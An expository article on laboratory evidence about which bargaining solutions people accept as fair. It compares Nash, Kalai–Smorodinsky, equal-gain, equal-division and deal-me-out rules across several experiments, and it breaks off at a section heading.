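# Which Bargaining Solutions Do People Accept as Fair? The Experimental Evidence

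## What do the main bargaining solutions prescribe, and how can their fairness be tested?

In game theory, two or more parties face a bargaining problem when they can all gain by reaching an agreement but want different agreements. For example, an employer and a trade union both lose from a strike, but they prefer different wages. For a long time, economists could say little more than that the better-placed party would get the larger share, until Nash (1950) showed in *The Bargaining Problem* that a few assumptions about two rational people are enough to single out one agreement.

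Other theorists replaced some of Nash's axioms and derived different solutions. The best-known alternative comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), whose *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* also derives a unique solution from four axioms. Each solution follows validly from its axioms, so the proofs don't show which one people will accept. Experimenters have studied that question since 1974, when Nydegger and Owen had pairs of undergraduates split a dollar.

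Theorists read a bargaining rule either as a description of the deal that the parties will strike or as a prescription, like an arbitrator's. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes the two readings. Nash intended a description, but also called the predicted agreements "fair bargains". The prescriptive reading is the one that matters to designers of AI safety specifications (formal statements of what an AI system must or must not bring about, against which others can check its behaviour), because a bargaining formula is one proposed way to merge several stakeholders' conflicting demands into a single specification. Stakeholders who never negotiated have little reason to accept the result unless the formula seems fair to them.

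### The problem and the axioms

Bargaining theory describes a negotiation between two parties, A and B, using only the set of payoff pairs they could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, or fallback, which is what each party receives if they don't agree. Either party can impose the fallback by refusing to agree, but any other outcome requires the consent of both.

Two negotiations with the same payoff set and the same fallbacks count as the same problem, whatever they are about, so every rule below gives them the same answer. It makes no difference who produced the money, who needs it or who promised what to whom. Kıbrıs notes that critics have attacked the theory for leaving these facts out.

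The payoffs in the theory are utilities, numbers that represent a person's choices among gambles. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed deal and a 40% chance of the best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise), the deal has utility 0.4 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Most experiments use money in place of utility, which amounts to assuming that the bargainers are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payout.

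An axiom is a property that a theorist thinks a bargaining rule ought to have. Six of them do most of the work:

- Pareto efficiency: no other feasible agreement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Splitting 100 dollars into 45 and 45 fails.
- Individual rationality: every party gets at least its fallback.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
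- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utility numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): removing options that the rule did not choose does not change its choice.
- Individual monotonicity: if B could now have at least as much as before at every payoff for A, and A's best possible payoff is the same as before, B does not end up with less.

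The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. With payoffs $x_A$ and $x_B$ and fallbacks $d_A$ and $d_B$, that means choosing, among the individually rational agreements, the one with the largest value of

$$(x_A - d_A)(x_B - d_B).$$

The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' utility gains over their fallbacks, is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) together. The proof starts from the agreement with the largest product and rescales both parties' utilities, as scale invariance allows, so that the fallbacks become 0 and this agreement becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore lies inside a larger, symmetric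 set bounded by the line on which the two utilities sum to 2. On that larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1). By IIA, removing the extra options does not change the choice.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to that last step and put individual monotonicity in the place of IIA. What results is the efficient agreement at which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. If $m_A$ is the most A could receive while B still gets its fallback, and $m_B$ likewise for B, the condition is

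$$\frac{x_A - d_A}{m_A - d_A} = \frac{x_B - d_B}{m_B - d_B}.$$

Four simpler rules are alternatives to these two. The equal-gain solution, which theorists often call egalitarian, gives each party the same gain over its fallback, so $x_A - d_A = x_B - d_B$. Equal division gives each party the same total payoff, $x_A = x_B$, whatever the fallbacks. Deal-me-out also divides equally unless one party's fallback is worth more than an equal share. That party then gets exactly its fallback, and the other gets the rest. The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest total payoff, $x_A + x_B$.

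### Splitting 100 dollars

Suppose A and B, both risk-neutral, can share 100 dollars. If they fail to agree, A gets 30 and B gets nothing.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and without a deal A gets 30 and B gets nothing. Agreement is then worth 70 more than disagreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which is largest when each party gains 35, so A ends with 65 and B with 35. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. That maximum is 70 for both, since A could take all 100 and B could leave A just 30, so the split is again 65/35. Equal gain also gives 65/35. Equal division gives 50/50, and so does deal-me-out, because 50 exceeds A's fallback of 30. The utilitarian sum doesn't single out a split, because every full split adds up to 100.

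Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal gain agree whenever risk-neutral bargainers divide a fixed sum. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that, under these conditions, every well-known axiomatic solution in the tradition of Nash gives a party half of the total, plus half the difference between its own fallback and the other side's. Here that is 50 + 15. Each extra dollar of fallback should therefore bring a bargainer fifty cents.

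If A's fallback rises to 60, the three solutions prescribe 80/20. Equal division still gives 50/50, which is no longer individually rational because A would get 10 dollars more by walking out. Deal-me-out gives 60/40. Under deal-me-out, a threat to leave counts only if leaving beats the deal on the table. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, contrast this reasoning with the habit of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula. With a fallback of 30, A would never abandon a deal worth 50, so B can ignore the fallback. With a fallback of 60, B has to match it but need not offer more.

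So an experimenter who watches people divide a fixed sum can learn whether fallbacks matter to them, and roughly how much, but not whether they follow Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. A 65/35 split fits both, as well as equal gain.

Strictly, this depends on risk neutrality. If both fallbacks are zero and B is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the money received, Nash gives B about 33 dollars and Kalai–Smorodinsky about 38. These numbers carry over from Kıbrıs, who works through the same problem with a tariff instead of cash. Under both rules B loses money by being cautious, and would do better to pretend to be less so. If both sides can misstate their attitude to risk when dividing a single good under the Nash rule, both claim to be as tolerant of risk as they can, and they end at equal division. But a five-dollar gap that depends on a utility function nobody can observe is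 a poor basis for a test.

### What separates the rules

A cap on one player's payoff better separates the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If both fallbacks stay at zero but B may receive at most 60, the Nash solution is still 50/50, because that split is still allowed and has the largest product of payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same share of the most they could receive, which is 100 for A and 60 for B. Each therefore gets 62.5% of their maximum, or 62.5 for A and 37.5 for B.

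Kalai–Smorodinsky violates IIA here because the cap removes only splits that the rule had not picked, yet B loses 12.5 dollars. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who would call a bargain fair when many others were possible should be willing to rule out some of those others without reopening the bargain. Someone could reply that the cap matters because B never could have hoped for more than 60, and so has less to claim.

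The Nash solution also has an awkward case, in which adding options leaves one party worse off. Suppose each party's best possible payoff is 1, each fallback is 0, and the feasible set has its outer corners at (0, 1), (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 0). The problem is symmetric, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each party 2/3. Adding the option (1/2, 1), along with the lotteries that mix it with the existing options, changes neither party's best possible payoff, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays the same. The Nash solution moves to the new option, which raises B's payoff from 2/3 to 1 and lowers A's from 2/3 to 1/2. Steinerberger (2026) proved in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* that, with payoffs scaled in this way, no bargaining problem puts the two solutions further apart.

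Making tokens worth more to one player than to the other separates the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions from the equalising rules. Suppose A and B divide 100 tokens, each worth one dollar to A and two dollars to B, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give each player 50 tokens, because doubling B's payoffs only changes their scale, which doesn't affect either solution. A leaves with 50 dollars and B with 100. Equal gain, equal division and deal-me-out all give A two thirds of the tokens, so that each player leaves with about 67 dollars. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of payoffs, gives B every token.

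| Rule | Fallbacks 30 and 0 | Fallbacks 60 and 0 | Fallbacks 0, B gets at most 60 | Fallbacks 0, tokens worth double to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 65/35 | 80/20 | 50/50 | 50/100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 65/35 | 80/20 | 62.5/37.5 | 50/100 |
| Equal gain | 65/35 | 80/20 | 50/50 | 67/67 |
| Equal division | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 67/67 |
| Deal-me-out | 50/50 | 60/40 | 50/50 | 67/67 |
| Utilitarian sum | any full split | any full split | any full split | 0/200 |

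(All entries are dollars, A's payoff first.)

Scale invariance keeps a bargaining solution from depending on the arbitrary units of utility. As the token case shows, a rule that satisfies it also cannot take account of one person receiving twice as much as the other. Equal gain, as Kıbrıs explains, treats the parties' payoffs as comparable, and anyone who cares about equal outcomes has to do the same.

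The next table shows which axioms each rule satisfies. The entries for the utilitarian sum follow Kıbrıs, and the others follow Navarro and Veszteg (2020), *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*.

| Rule | Pareto efficiency | Individual rationality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | IIA | Individual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
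| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Equal gain | weakly | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equal division | weakly | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Deal-me-out | weakly | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian sum | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

"Weakly" means that no alternative makes everyone better off, though one may help a single party without hurting the other. Suppose A can have up to 60 dollars and B up to 30, whatever the other gets. Strictly equal gains then mean 30 each, and the other 30 dollars A could have had go to nobody. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, therefore distinguish this strict version from one that requires efficiency first and then comes as close to equal gains as possible, which here gives A 60 and B 30.

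The utilitarian solution fails individual rationality because it ignores fallbacks. In the token case, B would get everything even if A had a fallback of 30 dollars. Small differences can also make the solution extreme. In a problem Steinerberger considers, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player about one half, but the utilitarian solution gives A the maximum of 1 and leaves B a very small amount.

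### Laboratory formats

Experimenters test these rules with a few games. In unstructured bargaining, two people exchange offers and messages freely until they reach a deal or run out of time. In the Nash demand game, both players state a demand at once, and each gets that amount only if the two demands add up to no more than the total. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, one player decides the split alone. In a binary lottery game, players bargain over lottery tickets. Each ticket adds to the holder's chance of winning a personal prize, so a player's share of the tickets measures that player's utility.

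The choice of game affects what we can conclude from a result. The ultimatum game favours whoever moves first, and the dictator game involves no bargaining. In the demand game, any pair of demands that adds up to the whole sum and gives each player at least their fallback is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. Players have to guess which equilibrium the other is aiming at, and an obvious number like 50 is a safe guess whether or not anyone thinks it fair. Unstructured bargaining requires less guessing and favours neither side, so it is the most natural setting for testing solutions that don't specify a procedure.

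Roth and Malouf had people bargain freely by computer terminal over lottery tickets, which set each player's chance of winning a prize. This payment method, called a binary lottery game, addresses the problem that experimenters can't observe people's utility functions. If someone wants the prize and ranks gambles as standard utility theory assumes, a 40% chance of winning has a utility of exactly 0.4 on a scale from 0 for no prize to 1 for the prize, however cautious that person is about money. The experimenter can also give the two players prizes of different sizes, $1.25 and $3.75 in one design. This changes only the scale of their utilities, so if bargainers divide the tickets differently because the prizes differ, scale invariance fails to describe their behavior.

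Experiments can also test the axioms one by one before testing the formulas. Navarro and Veszteg gave pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, which laid eggs that the participants sold for real money. The pairs could chat, exchange numerical proposals and use a calculator that showed both sides' earnings for any split. In some rounds one farmer's hens laid twice as many eggs, as in the token case above, which tested scale invariance. In others, a farmer paid a heavy tax on income above a threshold. If the threshold was higher than anything the farmer earned in the same situation without the tax, the tax removed only unchosen options, so the round tested IIA. Rounds with a lower threshold tested monotonicity. In several rounds, raising one farmer's fallback to 90 hens while the other had 30 made equal division conflict with individual rationality.

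### What counts as accepting a division as fair

Agreements that people reach with money at stake are the most direct evidence of what they will put up with, but they reflect need, impatience and weak alternatives as well as a sense of fairness. Suppose that A, with a fallback of 60 dollars, proposes 80/20, and that B, who otherwise gets nothing, signs. This shows that B prefers 20 dollars to nothing, but B may still think the deal outrageous. Some agreements reveal more. If A accepts 50/50 in the same situation, A gets 10 dollars less than the fallback, which narrow self-interest cannot explain. Refusals can reveal even more, because a person who turns down a profitable offer gives up money to reject it.

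Even then, a 50/50 deal may express a belief in equality, or it may simply be a focal point, an agreement that stands out, so that each party expects the other to expect it. Anbarci and Feltovich regard the two explanations as plausible and compatible, and do not choose between them. Agreements alone will rarely distinguish between them, since both can lead to the same deal.

Judgments by people with no stake avoid part of this difficulty. An experimenter can ask a third party to divide money between two strangers, or to rate an existing division. The third party gains nothing by favouring either side and does not have to coordinate with anyone, so the answer comes closer to a view about justice. But the third party gives up no money by being fair, so a judgment that A should get 65 is no evidence that B would accept 35. The judgment may also depend heavily on which facts the experimenter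 mentions.

Researchers can also survey people about which general rules they endorse for dividing gains or burdens. These surveys can include professional negotiators and cover problems too large for a laboratory, such as climate treaties. However, respondents may endorse whichever principle serves their own interests. They may also endorse the same principle but disagree about the division it implies. If A's fallback is 30, for example, two negotiators who both support "equal shares" could have different splits in mind, one thinking of equal division (50/50) and the other of equal gains (65/35).

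## Do real bargainers reach the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome?

Real bargainers usually don't reach the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome unless it gives both sides the same amount of money. Bargainers who can see each other's payoffs mostly move toward equal payoffs. They move away from equality when a fallback makes it costly for one side. The clearest exception to this pattern comes from an experiment that measured the bargainers' utilities rather than their money payoffs.

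### A dollar, a cap and sixty poker chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, recruited 60 male undergraduates and seated them in pairs across a table. Each student received a dollar for turning up. Ten of the pairs could share another dollar if they agreed how to divide it, and got nothing more if they didn't. All ten split it 50/50.

Another ten pairs did the same task, except that Player I could receive at most 60 cents. As the previous section showed, the Nash solution is still 50/50, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Player I only 37.5 cents and Player II 62.5. All ten pairs split the dollar 50/50 again.

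The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to Player I and one cent to Player II. As with the tokens worth double to one player, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide the chips equally, giving Player I 60 cents and Player II 30. All ten pairs instead gave Player I 20 chips and Player II 40, so each student left with 40 cents. Each pair earned 80 cents in total, compared with 90 under an equal division of the chips.

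Nydegger and Owen concluded that Nash's axioms describe behaviour well except for scale invariance, which fails because people compare their gains whenever they can. They suggested that two strangers in an unfamiliar situation fall back on a social norm, and that the most common norm for people in similar positions is to share equally. They also warned that an experiment with thirty pairs could not establish or refute any of the axioms.

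The capped condition is evidence against Kalai–Smorodinsky, but it is weaker evidence for Nash than it seems. The rule "give both players the same money" fits all thirty pairs, and a student following it would ignore the cap because 50/50 was still available. Since every fallback payoff was zero, the experiment also can't distinguish equal gain from equal division or deal-me-out.

Another reason for caution is that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes differed by only 12.5 cents, and few students would want to look greedy over 12.5 cents in front of the person they were taking it from. Roth and Malouf suspected that the face-to-face setting explained why the results had no variance, so they repeated the main conditions with students who typed to anonymous partners at computer terminals. When the chips were worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other, and both knew it, the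 agreements were no longer unanimous. The player with the one-cent chips got, on average, about 35 more chips out of 100 than the other, where equal money would have required 50 more. Of the 41 efficient agreements in this condition, 37 lay between equal chips and equal money, so anonymous players still tended towards equal money, but less strongly.

The result with the cap also held up. When chips had the same value for both players and one of them could hold at most 60, the other ended up with, on average, fewer than two chips more than the capped player. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the uncapped player 25 more.

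A more theoretical objection is that Nash's formula multiplies utilities, and Nydegger and Owen observed only cents. If the students with the two-cent chips were more cautious about risk than their partners, the Nash solution would have given them less money. This explanation is hard to believe, because all ten of those students would have had to be more cautious than their partners by the same amount in every pair.

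Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes two ways to answer the objection. The experimenter can design the game so that attitudes to risk can't affect it, as lottery-ticket experiments do, or measure those attitudes directly. Nydegger (1977), in *Independent utility scaling and the Nash bargaining model*, measured them and repeated the 1974 experiment with a separate utility scale for each player. Two of the findings changed. Scale invariance now seemed to hold, and when Nydegger introduced "irrelevant" options into the bargaining, the Kalai–Smorodinsky monotonicity axiom described the bargainers as well as the Nash model did.

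This fits the explanation from 1974. Two people whose payoffs are on separately constructed scales have no common unit for comparing them, so they can't equalise them. The Nash solution may therefore describe bargaining reasonably well when comparison is impossible, but in most negotiations about money both sides can compare what they get. The 1977 result also means that the Nash solution clearly outperformed Kalai–Smorodinsky in the capped condition partly because people were bargaining in cash.

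The Nash solution has had at least one other success. In *Assessing the Predictive Accuracy of Two Utility-Based Theories*, Eliashberg, LaTour and colleagues simulated negotiations in a marketing channel (the firms through which a product reaches its buyers) and varied the parties' power and information. Nash's theory predicted the outcomes significantly better than either a random model or group decision theory. But beating a random model isn't a demanding test, and neither competitor was an equal split, the Nash solution's strongest rival elsewhere.

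### Twelve situations in Paris and Tokyo

The largest direct comparison of the rules is the hen-farm experiment of Navarro and Veszteg. Its 210 participants, 102 in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, were nearly all students. Most of them bargained in twelve situations, each with a new anonymous partner. Participants earned about 11 euros or 1,100 yen on average, plus a fee for attending.

Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with six rules: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal gain, equal division, deal-me-out, and a rule that divides earnings in proportion to the fallbacks. They measured success in two ways. One is the share of agreements that match a rule exactly. The other is the average distance, in hens, between the agreed division and the one that the rule prescribes. (This is a straight-line distance between two pairs of numbers, so moving ten hens from one farmer to the other counts as about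 14.)

| Rule | Exact matches, all 12 situations | Exact matches, 10 situations | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 45.5% | 36% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 14% | 17.3 |
| Equal gain | 24.4% | 9% | 15.2 |
| Proportional to fallbacks | 19.3% | 4% | 23.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 5% | 17.3 |

The matches add up to more than 100% because the rules often prescribe the same outcome. In the first situation the two farms are identical, and all six rules prescribe 75 hens each. In the last, one farmer faces a tax on high earnings, and five of the six rules still prescribe 75 each. Nearly everyone agreed on 75 each in both situations, which raises the share of matches for any rule that prescribes it. The middle column excludes these two situations, using the lists of agreements that Navarro and Veszteg published. Without them, the Nash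 solution's share of matches falls by half.

That last situation is also a much larger version of the capped dollar. The tax takes 66% of what one farmer earns above 75 hens, which lowers the most that farmer can get but leaves the equal split available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore gives the taxed farmer 66 hens and the other farmer 84. Of the 86 pairs that reached an agreement, 80 chose 75 each and none chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky division.

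Another situation repeats the poker-chip problem. One farmer's hens lay twice as many eggs as the other's, and both farmers have a fallback of 30 hens. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky prescribe 75 hens each, and 15 of the 92 agreements matched that split. Equal earnings require 50 hens for the farmer with the better layers and 100 for the other, and 59 agreements matched that. Only five agreements matched the 60 and 90 hens that would give the farmers equal gains over their fallbacks.

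Equal division and deal-me-out prescribe the same thing until one side's fallback exceeds an equal share. Five of the situations crossed that line, and in those the stronger farmer could always do better than an equal split by clicking a button marked "quit without agreement". Many of them took the equal split anyway. How many depended on the price:

| Fallback earnings | Equal earnings | What the stronger side gives up | Agreements on equal earnings |
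|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 60 | 100 each | 17% of its fallback | 36 of 81 |
| 90 and 30 | 75 each | 17% | 14 of 76 |
| 180 and 30 (two situations) | 100 each | 44% | 32 of 165 |
| 180 and 30, weaker side taxed above 45 | 68 each | 62% | 0 of 82 |

About a fifth of the agreements were exactly equal even when an equal split gave the stronger side 44% less than it could have had by leaving, but none were when it gave 62% less. Navarro and Veszteg note that their design can't show where between these two figures people stop accepting equal splits.

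The last row differs in more than how much must be given up for equality. The tax there takes most of what the weaker farmer gains from extra hens, so equality leaves the pair with about 137 units in total, compared with 210 if they had failed to agree. Participants may have refused to give up so much for equality, or they may have refused to waste so much, and the experiment doesn't separate these motives.

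In a little over half of the agreements where someone accepted less than their fallback, the weaker farmer opened by proposing equal earnings and refused anything lower. Most of these opening proposals became the final deal, 76% of them in Paris and 84% in Tokyo. The weaker farmer had no real threat, since the stronger one would have lost nothing if talks broke down. Yet the stronger farmer gave in to a demand that a selfish player would have rejected. This may be partly because the computer reassigned roles each round, so a generous player could hope to meet a generous partner when the positions were reversed. One Paris student even talked a partner into a 130–20 division by promising that they could balance things out later, though neither could know whether they would meet again.

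Deal-me-out has the smallest distance from actual agreements because it follows equal division where equality causes little loss and the fallback otherwise. Equal division matches agreements slightly more often, but its misses can be large. Where equality causes a 62% loss, equal division is about 80 units from the typical agreement.

Neither rule describes everyone well. Together they account for 48% of the agreements, and some of the rest look like people settling on a round number. In the situation where both farmers had ordinary hens and fallbacks of 90 and 30, the most common deal was 100–50, which matches none of the six rules. The Nash solution's better results may also be partly due to the design. It matched more agreements than equal division in two of the taxed situations, but there Navarro and Veszteg had deliberately set the tax to begin exactly at the Nash division, to test an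 axiom, which gave bargainers a separate reason to stop at that point.

When Navarro and Veszteg regressed the agreements on the predictions of all six rules at once, equal division, deal-me-out and Kalai–Smorodinsky each added explanatory power, and combinations of rules explained roughly 61% of the variation. Kalai–Smorodinsky may thus help predict agreements even though almost nobody agrees on its exact outcome. In a repeat with 84 new participants, who divided plain tokens instead of hens, deal-me-out again came closest to the agreements, and equal division and deal-me-out had the most exact matches.

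### When the buyer is short of money

In all these experiments the bargainers divide a fixed number of things. In most trades the bargainers also decide how much there is to divide, because a larger order creates a larger gain. In *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025) tested the Nash solution against Kalai's proportional solution in that setting.

Economists often shorten Kalai's proportional solution (1977) to "Kalai", which makes it easy to confuse with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (1975). The proportional solution divides the gains in the same ratio in every bargaining problem, and with equal weights it is the equal-gain solution. Kalai–Smorodinsky divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have gained, so the ratio changes from problem to problem. Only Kalai–Smorodinsky satisfies scale invariance, so evidence for one solution can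 be evidence against the other.

In the 2021 working-paper version, Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment in which 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, each played either buyer or seller in all thirty rounds. In each round, new pairs had two minutes to agree on a quantity of a good and a payment in tokens. The buyer earned the value of the goods minus the tokens paid, and the seller earned the tokens minus the cost of production. If they failed to agree, both earned nothing. Sliders on the screen showed both players' earnings for any proposal.

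The experimenters varied how many tokens the buyer had. With 315 tokens, the buyer can pay any reasonable price, so the pair can produce the four units that create the largest total gain, 103 points, and divide it freely. The Nash and equal-gain solutions then both give each side 51.5. With 30 or 60 tokens, the buyer runs out before the seller has produced four units, and the total can then increase only if the seller produces more for the same payment. Each extra unit is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, so the product of their gains keeps rising for a while past the point of equal gains. The Nash solution therefore gives the buyer who is short of money the larger gain, while under the equal-gain solution both sides gain the same amount but the total is smaller.

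| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's gain, Nash | Buyer's gain, Kalai's proportional solution | Buyer's actual gain | Seller's actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 25.1 |

(Gains are in points, and the actual gains are averages over agreements.)

The bargainers stayed within about two points of equal gain throughout. When the buyer had 30 tokens, they earned about 53 points between them, roughly 20 fewer than under the Nash solution. The buyer would have earned about 26 points more under Nash, and the seller five or six fewer. The Nash solution also implies that a buyer with 60 tokens earns more than one with 315, but this did not happen. It could fit the results if buyers lost bargaining power as they lost money, but Duffy and colleagues calculate that the buyer's weight would have to fall from 0.5 to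 0.31 and then to 0.15, and no theory explains those numbers.

Duffy and colleagues didn't test the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, reasoning that it responds to the buyer's shortage of money much as Nash does. Applying its formula to their payoff functions gives the buyer about 60 points with 60 tokens and about 57 with 30, which is even further from the observed outcomes than the Nash figures. So the "Kalai beats Nash" result in this literature is evidence against Kalai–Smorodinsky.

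Because the fallbacks were zero, equal gain, equal division and deal-me-out all give the same split here, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It also doesn't settle why people ended up with equal shares. Buyers who made the first offer asked for about nine percentage points more of the total than they eventually got, and the pairs with 30 tokens went through about eleven proposals a round. Duffy and colleagues infer that the equal split came from haggling, not from an inherent desire for fairness. This inference seems too quick, because a person can open with a greedy offer and still refuse to accept less than half. If both sides do that, haggling will lead them to an equal split.

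### Which axioms survive

People who reach a deal usually reach an efficient one. In the hen-farm experiment, 99% of agreements divided all 150 hens. However, 14% of pairs reached no agreement, although every pair had some division that would have left both sides better off than their fallbacks. Navarro and Veszteg found that in about two thirds of these failures, the side with the worse fallback refused to earn less than its partner, even when the partner's first offer was worth more than that fallback. These refusals make it hard to assume that bargainers in unequal positions will reach efficient outcomes.

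Symmetry is in better shape. With identical farms, 94 of 105 pairs agreed on equal numbers of hens.

Scale invariance fails wherever people can compare payoffs. Navarro and Veszteg estimate that a farmer received about 16 fewer hens if his own hens laid an extra egg, and about 20 more if his partner's did. The 1974 experiment with poker chips had the same result, and only Nydegger's experiment with separately measured utilities favors scale invariance.

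The results in Paris and Tokyo supported both independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and individual monotonicity. A tax that removed only options nobody was choosing had no significant effect on what the farmers earned. In the two situations where the tax ruled out the deals people otherwise made, the taxed farmer earned about 11 units less, as monotonicity requires. However, one of the direct comparisons behind this result, between two situations in Paris, showed no significant difference. The support for IIA is also limited, because these experiments nearly always left the equal-money division available when they removed something else. Other experimenters do find violations when equality competes with a larger total.

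Bargainers who satisfy monotonicity, efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives can't also be scale-invariant, because Nash's four axioms together allow only the Nash solution, which isn't monotonic. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies all of the first four axioms, but equal gain, equal division and deal-me-out do if only weak efficiency is required.

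Navarro and Veszteg use a seventh axiom, midpoint domination, to narrow down these three. It requires that each party get at least half of the most it could have had while the other still got its fallback. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always satisfy it. Overall, 89% of the agreements did too, but only a third did in the situation where one farmer's hens laid double, because equal earnings there give the more productive farmer less than the midpoint. Equal gain satisfies the axiom in all twelve situations, so Navarro and Veszteg take these violations as evidence for equal division and deal-me-out instead.

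The axiom of individual rationality would decide between those two, but the evidence on it is mixed. Nash thought it too obvious to defend, as did Kalai and Smorodinsky. In Paris and Tokyo, 85% of the agreements satisfied it, but in two of the five situations where it conflicted with equal earnings, fewer than half did.

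## How does what each side knows change the agreement?

The students who divided poker chips in Nydegger and Owen's experiment knew what a chip was worth to the person across the table. Bargainers outside the laboratory, such as a buyer and a seller, rarely know this about each other. Nash's theory implies that once both sides know each other's utilities for every possible agreement, no further information about the payoffs should change the outcome. Alvin Roth and several colleagues tested this prediction between 1979 and 1982, and it failed. Bargainers who knew both sides' money payoffs moved towards equal money, while those who didn't mostly split equally whatever quantity they could both see.

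### How lottery tickets measure utility

Early experimenters treated a dollar as a unit of utility. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, this did not persuade game theorists, because Nash's theory attributes every difference between two bargainers to their utilities, while the experimenters assumed that everybody's utility was the same. Binary lottery games avoid this assumption. In these games, the players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, and each player has a personal large prize $L$ and a small prize $s$ (often zero), which the player gets after losing the lottery or failing to agree. If $u$ is a player's utility for money, a share $p$ of the tickets has an expected utility of $p\,u(L) + (1-p)\,u(s)$. Since the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, the experimenter can set $u(s) = 0$ and $u(L) = 1$, which makes the expected utility equal to $p$.

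Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008) emphasise in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* that the shape of $u$ does not affect the utility of lottery tickets. For example, suppose the prizes are 16 dollars and nothing, and a cautious player's utility is the square root of the money received. On a scale from 0 to 1, 40% of the 16 dollars in cash has a utility of 0.63 for this player but 0.4 for a risk-neutral one. Forty tickets, which give a 40% chance of the 16 dollars, have a utility of 0.4 for both, because either player can end up only with 16 dollars or nothing.

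The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale-invariant, so their predictions don't depend on the size of the prizes. Each player can see how the tickets are split and therefore already knows both utilities, so learning the size of the other's prize adds nothing that either formula uses. If players care only about their own winnings, telling them about the other's prize should not change the deal.

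### The $1.25 prize and the $3.75 prize

Roth and Malouf first ran such games in 1979, with anonymous partners at computer terminals. Each player played four games in random order against different opponents. In 11 pairs, both players knew both prizes. In another eight, each player knew only their own prize, and the experimenters blocked any message that revealed it.

In two of the games, both prizes were $1. In the other two, player 1 could win $1.25 and player 2 $3.75. One game of each kind also capped player 2 at 60 tickets. The table gives the average gap (player 1's tickets minus player 2's) next to the gap each rule prescribes.

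| Prizes (players 1 and 2) | Cap on player 2 | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Both know both prizes | Each knows own prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.91 | −1.32 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.60 | −2.50 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.64 | 2.50 |

When players knew only their own prizes, the Nash solution predicted the gap between the two players' tickets to within three tickets in every game. When they knew both prizes and the prizes differed, it was off by 20 to 35 tickets. A gap of 34.60 gives the player with the smaller prize about 67 tickets, a little over two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected money. The player with the larger prize still had higher expected winnings, about $1.23 against 84 cents.

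Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts poorly here too. With equal prizes the cap made almost no difference, just as in the cash experiments, and here unobserved attitudes to risk can't explain the result. In the last game, the fully informed pairs came close to the predicted gap of 25, but apparently by coincidence, because the same pairs had a gap of 34.60 without the cap. If the cap had any effect, it narrowed the gap, whereas Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts that it should widen.

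These samples are small. When the prizes were unequal, the gaps between fully informed pairs had a standard deviation of about 20 tickets, compared with less than five for pairs who didn't know each other's prizes. So full information made agreements less predictable as well as changing the average.

### Scale invariance, or equal shares of what both can see?

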